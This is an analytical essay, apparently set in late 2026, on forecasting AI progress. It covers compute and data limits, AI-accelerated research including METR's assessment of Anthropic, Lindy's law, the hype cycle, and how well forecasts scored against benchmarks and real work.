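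Data has no comparable timetable. Developers have repeatedly found new ways to generate training data when the old supply ran short, and nobody knows how long they can continue. Governments or companies may also decide to limit the inputs. New York has put a moratorium on new data centres, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

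These figures suggest that compute can keep growing quickly for two to four more years, though probably by less than fivefold a year. They are much less useful for forecasting the 2030s, because companies have yet to order much of the equipment. They also don't account for the possibility that AI will find better algorithms that reduce how much compute developers need.

### AI that speeds up AI research

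On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate can only fall. But if AI helps build better AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that its doubling time gets shorter. An intelligence explosion is an extreme form of this, in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people within a few years, months or even days.

Whether feedback leads to acceleration depends on how much it strengthens research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose compute is fixed and AI does all the research. If A is algorithmic efficiency and the amount of research grows in proportion to it, then

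growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

The constant c sets the starting pace, λ measures how much additional research helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ − β is 0.2, the next three doublings take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and the formula reaches infinity in just under four years. If λ − β is −0.2, they take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

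No real quantity becomes infinite. When AI models help build their successors, developers still have to train and test each model before it can help with the next, and that step is hard to speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth towards infinity on a definite date requires the time per cycle, which it calls the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, for example if capability grows by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years.

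Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress, so their model leaves out this kind of acceleration. If AI labour can replace some of that compute, the proportional column in the table of doubling times is too pessimistic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that such feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

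METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. In the published measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

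The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued no faster than before. That argument is much harder to maintain when newer, unreleased internal models are included. Epoch AI's field-wide data leave out those models, so a recent trend break might not show up in them.

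METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If we apply that share to the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than 2 times. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

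Readers cannot check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted this evidence, saying the details could help competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

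METR took no payment, which makes its judgement more credible than the company's own. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Still, the public evidence supports "faster than before" much better than "twice as fast, mostly because of AI".

### How strong is the feedback?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three to double the total from two to four.

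Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, research output is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times as much work. Cotra first estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much, then raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

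The result depends heavily on the weight given to researchers' work. Tripling output would take 5 times as much work if that weight were two thirds instead of a half, and 27 times as much if it were one third. Staff reports are weak confirmation, since people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But as is usual with early data, a single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether or when another will follow.

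Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's report made him much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three stages.

The first link is from capability to research labour, and here a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The second is from labour to total research effort. Extra labour would have made little difference if experiments were already a strict bottleneck, so the recent speed-up is evidence that they aren't. The bottleneck could still appear later, and some algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, with more compute. The third link is from research effort back to capability, and Davidson thinks the evidence for it has become only a little stronger. Overall, Davidson thinks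 it "could go either way".

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. Writing in September, before METR's assessment, Naam estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, even if AI did all the research. The main reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that steady progress takes exponentially more resources, and that AI's gains on benchmarks shrink when it does real research. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

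A simple calculation shows how far METR's figures conflict with Naam's. Let s be the further progress that each unit of progress produces through the loop. That progress produces more in turn, so one unit becomes 1 + s + s² + …, which equals 1/(1 − s) if s is less than 1. At s = 1, the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to an s of 0.1 to 0.2, at which feedback makes progress 11 to 25% faster.

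| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Pace without AI's help | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 |

METR's central estimate implies a feedback loop two to four times as strong as Naam's estimate, but still well below the self-sustaining level. METR's low estimate matches his. The formula is crude because it assumes the pace has settled and s is constant, but s probably rises as AI takes over more of the research. Even so, a doubling of the pace is compatible with feedback that gives progress a large boost and then adds nothing more.

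Other sceptics expect efficiency to decline gradually. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as developers apply more agents and compute to a problem, more work gets lost or repeated, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. In an earlier research note, METR (2026) considers whether acceleration could be limited by shortages of data, compute and experiments, or by AI skills too narrow to help with all of the research. It does not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

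Forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier measured how METR's doubling times were shortening, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Lindy's law

If the causes remain this uncertain, we may still learn something from the trend's age. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone is looking. Alexander cites the solar forecasts and the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates were about to level off.

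Alexander prefers to forecast from causes where we understand them. For a process we know nothing about, the default should be Lindy's law, which holds that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Suppose we come upon a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is unlikely to erupt within the next hour, because that would mean we had happened to arrive at the very end of a 100,000-year wait.

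To put a number on this, let the trend's total length be D and assume that we look at a random moment in it. The fraction already over, T/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than x years longer if D is greater than T + x, which means that T/D is less than T/(T + x). Therefore

P(lasts longer than x) = T / (T + x)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made T seven years. The chance that the trend lasts more than two further years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves the 22% chance Alexander gives for it ending sooner. The chance of lasting more than x further years is one half when x equals T, so the median remaining time is seven years.

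The answer depends on when the trend began, which is partly a matter of choice.

| Trend dated from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2019 (the scaling era) | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 (the faster pace) | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

These dates describe different trends. The first row covers rapid progress in neural networks generally, and the last covers the pace since reasoning models arrived. Alexander applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape", so that pace could end with a return to slower exponential growth or with a further acceleration. The 22% is therefore not the probability of a plateau. By the same standard, the trend that began in 2019 arguably ended in 2024, when the doubling time shortened.

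People also don't examine trends at random moments. Few paid attention to AI's progress in 2019, and many do now because it has become impressive. If the number of people asking about a trend grows in proportion to its age, most of them ask late in its life, and the formula becomes (T/(T + x))². The chance of a seven-year trend ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%, and the median remaining time falls from seven years to just under three.

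The formula's median forecast is that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander writes that this is how long it will continue "on average", but the mean is infinite because the formula gives such high probabilities to very long trends. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the mean remaining time is 19 years if we count only the next 100 years, and 35 if we count the next 1,000. Anyone who multiplies costs or benefits by these probabilities will therefore get an answer that depends mostly on an arbitrary cut-off.

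Lindy's law is also wrong for things that wear out or use something up. A 95-year-old, for example, will probably not live to 190. AI's growth uses up electricity grid capacity and investors' budgets, and it does so faster the longer exponential growth continues. World nuclear capacity had grown for nearly 30 years when its growth almost stopped in the late 1980s. Lindy's law would have implied only about a 15% chance of that happening within five years. Orders for new reactors would have been a better guide, because reactors take years to build. Orders for transformers and turbines could serve the same purpose for AI.

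### Who has to make the case?

Alexander concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level bears the burden of proof. They should either offer a model of what drives progress and say how it differs from existing ones, or explain why Lindy's law should not be the default.

This demand is fair if someone's only argument is that exponentials always flatten, because that argument gives no date. "Never" is also a much stronger claim than "not soon", because it requires growth to have a ceiling below the level in question.

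But Lindy's law doesn't support confident extrapolation either, because it gives a seven-year trend only a 58% chance of lasting five more years. Someone who is 95% sure the trend will continue until 2031 is therefore claiming nearly as much extra knowledge as someone who is 95% sure it won't, and should explain where that knowledge comes from. Extrapolators often also predict the pace, such as a doubling every 3.6 months. That pace is a more recent trend, so under the same law it is likely to last a much shorter time.

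The burden of proof should depend on how far a forecast departs from what the known causes support. For 2027, it falls mainly on those who predict a plateau, because the largest data centres are still growing quickly and METR found no near-term bottleneck. For 2035, it falls more on those who extend the present trend, who need to explain where hundreds of gigawatts will come from or why AI will improve its algorithms fast enough to manage without them.

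## How to test whether AI has been overhyped

The burden of proof should also depend on how well each side has forecast so far. Critics often accuse people who predict rapid AI progress of hype, and anyone can check that accusation once the date of a forecast has passed. Before then, many commentators take the shortcut of assuming that hype follows a regular course and that AI's position on it shows what will happen next.

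### The hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has charted this course since 1995 as the hype cycle. A breakthrough or a product launch starts the cycle. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint. Expectations then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off at a "plateau of productivity", where people use the technology routinely. Each year Gartner places a few dozen technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

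The hype cycle chart combines two curves that need not move together. The hump on the left shows expectations, while the rise on the right is closer to an S-curve of technical maturity. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked in Gartner's data for technologies that had followed the cycle and found inconsistencies in the reports. They thought the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery was worth keeping, but not necessarily the model itself.

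In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared for one year and never returned. About a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete before they had any real success. Mullany's count is informal, and because Gartner sometimes renames a technology, a few of the one-year entries may have survived under other names.

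In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many spread without a trough of disappointment, and about six in ten of those that fall into one never recover. Even if AI is in the trough, that alone is not a good reason to expect it to recover.

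A fall in expectations doesn't mean that capability has stopped improving. Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its Hype Cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Between those years, developers introduced reasoning models and capability began to grow faster.

### Early forecasts that failed

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have made confident forecasts with specific deadlines, and the best-documented failure is in machine translation. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, expected machines to translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

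The US government paid for a decade of research on machine translation, then asked a committee to assess the results. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful version. American funding for the research collapsed after the report.

Other pioneers made equally bold forecasts.

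| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machines translate in important fields | 1959 at the latest | A free public service appeared in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest, with the Robbins conjecture |
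| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Not yet |

Three of the four predictions came true about 30 or 40 years late. They were still hype, because a government that invested in 1954 for results by 1959 got nothing it could use. The failure didn't show that machine translation was impossible, but funders acted for years as if it had.

The Georgetown-IBM translation program shown in 1954 had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers chose sentences to suit. The demonstration was therefore almost certain to succeed whether or not the method would ever work on ordinary Russian. Reporters could have tested the method by asking for a translation of a page its makers had not seen. Comparing machine translation with human translators on speed, accuracy and cost was another real test, but the ALPAC committee did not publish that comparison until 1966.

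### What counts as evidence

An observation helps to separate real progress from hype only if it is much likelier under one than under the other. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if progress is real) / P(observation if it is hype)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind, however impressive it looks. "Real" and "hype" have to refer to a dated forecast, such as "AI will do a quarter of paid remote work by 2028", because the same technology can be ahead of one forecast and behind another.

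The table starts from even odds. Its percentages are rough guesses to show how the arithmetic works, and readers may prefer their own.

| Observation | Chance if real | Chance if hype | Ratio | Belief that it is real, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy press coverage | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Rising share prices | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Record investment | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
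| A new record on a public benchmark | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Customers stay after a price rise | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | 74% |
| AI completes a fast-rising share of paid jobs to a professional standard | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |

We can multiply these ratios only if the observations are independent. If a benchmark record leads to a hundred newspaper articles, which lift a share price, which brings in new investment, then all of these are mostly one observation.

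Press attention is the weakest evidence because journalists cover promising and disappointing technologies alike. In *「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender accuse the media of amplifying AI companies' claims. They argue that the hacking incidents of 2026 were mainly security failures and that the year's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Their criticism of the press is a good reason to ignore the volume of coverage. But AI has now solved hundreds of important open problems, which counts heavily against their dismissal of the mathematics.

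Investment reflects what investors expect. The record spending that the AI100 panel noted is weak evidence that AI has not been overhyped, because a boom that ends badly also has record spending. Investment still helps forecast capability, since it pays for the computing power that causes progress.

Share prices are harder still to interpret because they respond to changes in expectations. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025, according to the panel's report, which Constantin summarises. Investors had become more optimistic about AI chips, rightly or wrongly. A fall in prices is equally ambiguous, because shares can be overpriced even when demand for the product is real. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and late 2001, while its annual sales nearly doubled from 1999 to 2001.

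A benchmark record is better evidence, but its strength depends on the test. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, or its developer has tuned it for that test, a high score is likely even without any general improvement. A high score is stronger evidence when the questions are too new for anyone to have trained on them, or when the grading standard is close to what an employer would accept.

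METR (2025) compared automatic and manual grading of AI on real software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted issues from open-source projects, and 38% of its solutions passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Because the sample was so small, the true share could have been as high as 18%, which is still less than half the automatic score. The model often got the core of the code right, so a person could have finished the job, but passing the tests was easier than producing code that was ready to merge.

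Repeat use is stronger evidence because disappointed users tend to leave. For example, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. But that amount is based on list prices, which the researchers do not pay themselves, and part of the rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

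In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep its AI agents. These researchers build AI, so they may well overrate it, and the choice was hypothetical. Whether customers renew at a higher price is a cleaner test.

### How AI forecasts have scored

The most direct way to test for hype is to check forecasts that gave a date and a number. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Many came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

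| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
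| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

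The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It missed by about 28 years. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

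Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. That counts as hype under the definition used here, but a planner who allowed an extra year would have done well. By contrast, Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true 29 years late.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, has also held up better than its critics expected. Todd cites its creators' estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting an annual rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

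An earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, showed the same pattern. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reviews the forecasts on four questions about AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

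When an event that forecasters gave a 7% chance happens, they may just have been unlucky. Repeated misses in the same direction, by different groups and in different years, are much better evidence that people expected too little of AI.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. Second, Todd underrated small gains near the bottom of a scale. If a benchmark score doubles from 2% to 4%, steady progress suggests that a score of 10% will next rise to about 20%, not 12%. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for 2026 was a similar compromise between two trends, and it was also too low.

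### How the choice of questions affects the score

Todd wrote in October 2026, when several of the questions had deadlines at the end of the year. Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find, because a forecast that is too low can already be proved wrong, while one that is too high can't be until the deadline passes. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looked too high but couldn't be scored yet. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, which arrived more than three years early.

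The questions also overlap, so the four results are closer to one or two independent observations. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium Prize problem all concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in these same areas and warned that it may not extend to others.

Forecasting panels prefer questions about measures such as benchmark scores or revenue because the organisers need an outcome that everyone will accept. It's much harder to write a question about whether AI gives good strategic advice.

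Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who had promised an economic transformation by 2026 was overhyping AI.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Todd's article. Most forecasters underestimated both AI's progress on mathematics and programming tests and the revenue of AI companies, but their record doesn't show whether people underestimate how much ordinary work AI can do.

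### What OpenAI and Google found in their own offices

AI companies can observe ordinary work because their researchers hand real tasks to AI agents all day. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post added that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

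Fortune (2026) reports that people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

A second post, the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), examined how the agents' performance varied across tasks. According to EconoTimes, between August and mid-October agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code to run and serve models. Agents also succeeded without help less often as tasks got longer.

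Naam used data like these to argue that the most influential charts in AI are wrong. At 80% success, time horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal figure. Naam does not blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but thinks they should now change their minds.

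The gap looks different at 50% success. We can fit METR's formula for time horizons to OpenAI's success rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

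The implied 80% horizon for October is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours, but it is close to the roughly 12 minutes Naam reports for OpenAI. The implied 50% horizon is about an eighteenth of the 40 hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra from METR's longer tasks. This gap is very large, but about half the size of the gap at 80%.

The growth rates differ even more. Over the seven months, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew at a pace that would take about 19 months to double. Naam's argument that real-world progress is far slower than the forecasts depends on using the 80% horizon, and the same four percentages support a much milder conclusion at 50%.

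OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers gave them harder tasks of the same length as they got better, the figures understate progress. The figures overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent and kept the rest for themselves.

Google's internal record supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. By contrast, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The companies may differ in how much AI speeds up their research, but they may also be measuring different things.

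### Objections to the comparison

Naam considers three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right starting point. METR did not measure the long horizons in the comparison. Naam inferred them from ECI scores, and the relation between scores and horizons could fail for the newest models. The inference gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September, but Todd wrote in late October that a forecast of 6 hours at the end of the year seemed on track. Even 6 hours is 30 times as long as 12 minutes. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times behind METR's tasks could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would not explain a 30-fold difference either.

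Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would reveal little about the best systems. Such a lead could explain part of Naam's largest ratios, which compare the best model from any company with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam calls its redactions in METR's report irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

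The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make an experiment succeed that was bound to fail. Suppose 10% of real tasks are impossible. An agent must then succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. On a curve with that slope, the stricter requirement cuts the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its length. If 17 or 18% of tasks were impossible, that would account for the whole 33-fold gap, though on a steeper curve it would account for only part of it.

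The same share of impossible tasks would only halve the 50% horizon, so it can't explain an 18-fold gap. The comparison at 50% is therefore more trustworthy than the one at 80%, whatever the true share is, and it still shows far longer horizons on benchmarks than on ordinary work.

Success without help is also a demanding standard. Fortune reported in September that more than half of the successful longer tasks needed an intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some human help were succeeding on more than 70% of tasks of four to eight hours. A company that wants to replace its researchers should look at the 35% success rate without help, but one that wants them to get more done should look at the higher figure and at how much time the interventions take.

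### Tasks that need judgement

Judgement tasks help test whether AI has been overhyped because it is hard to train models on them. A programmer can train a model by rerunning a test suite thousands of times, but a choice of research direction can't be checked that way because its success may take years to show. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks such as designing evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

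Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models' evaluation designs had improved. METR rated the best designs a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

Ratings like these are hard to turn into a growth curve because they depend on a few experts' opinions and the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit. Matt Putz, one of the evaluation's designers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI's effects will take decades, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

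### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to the last row of the likelihood-ratio table. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's.

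In October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, the new model reached it on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached it on about 21%.

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year would be very unlikely if AI were improving only at questions a computer can mark. People evaluated the work, and the projects were real jobs with messy outputs such as videos and floor plans. With 240 projects, chance could move the latest figure by about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise.

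But the index scores each project as pass or fail, so an animation that is 90% right still fails. As with the open problems in mathematics, this threshold may make the agents' improvement look more sudden than it was. The freelance projects also come with a complete brief, whereas much office work starts with an unclear request, and someone has to find out what the client wants.

A 41.3% success rate also doesn't mean that a client could hand over 41.3% of such work. The client doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will fail, so someone has to check all of them. A freelancer whose work was unacceptable more than half the time would soon lose their customers. Agents can still be useful at that level because running them again costs little, provided that checking a result takes much less time than producing it.

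### How AI can beat the forecasts and still disappoint at work

The measures in the next table cover different periods and have different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% (end of 2025) | 94% (September 2026) |
| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
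| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours done without help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Evaluations designed for METR | "clearly below the bar" (2025) | "borderline above the bar" (November 2026) |

AI improved in all four rows, but its latest results are best where a computer can check the answer. Todd's forecasters mostly answered questions like the one in the first row, and they expected too little progress. Naam is concerned with work like that in the third row, where people expect too much if they take benchmark horizons literally. By November 2026, the forecast that "AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a person a week" had come true on METR's tests, but a manager who took it to mean an agent could replace a programmer for a week would have been disappointed.

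When growth is exponential, a large gap in level can amount to a fairly short delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons at work stay at one thirty-third of them, horizons at work will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months had taken up to 18 months.

The delay would be longer if the gap is widening. At the five-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's success rates, its 50% horizon would take about 21 months to grow from 2.2 hours to 40. At the pace of its 80% horizon, the same eighteenfold growth would take more than six years. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which pace is right, and what researchers delegate changed during that time. OpenAI has proposed that all the leading developers publish such indicators. Figures from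 Anthropic would be especially informative, because METR found the strongest signs of acceleration there.
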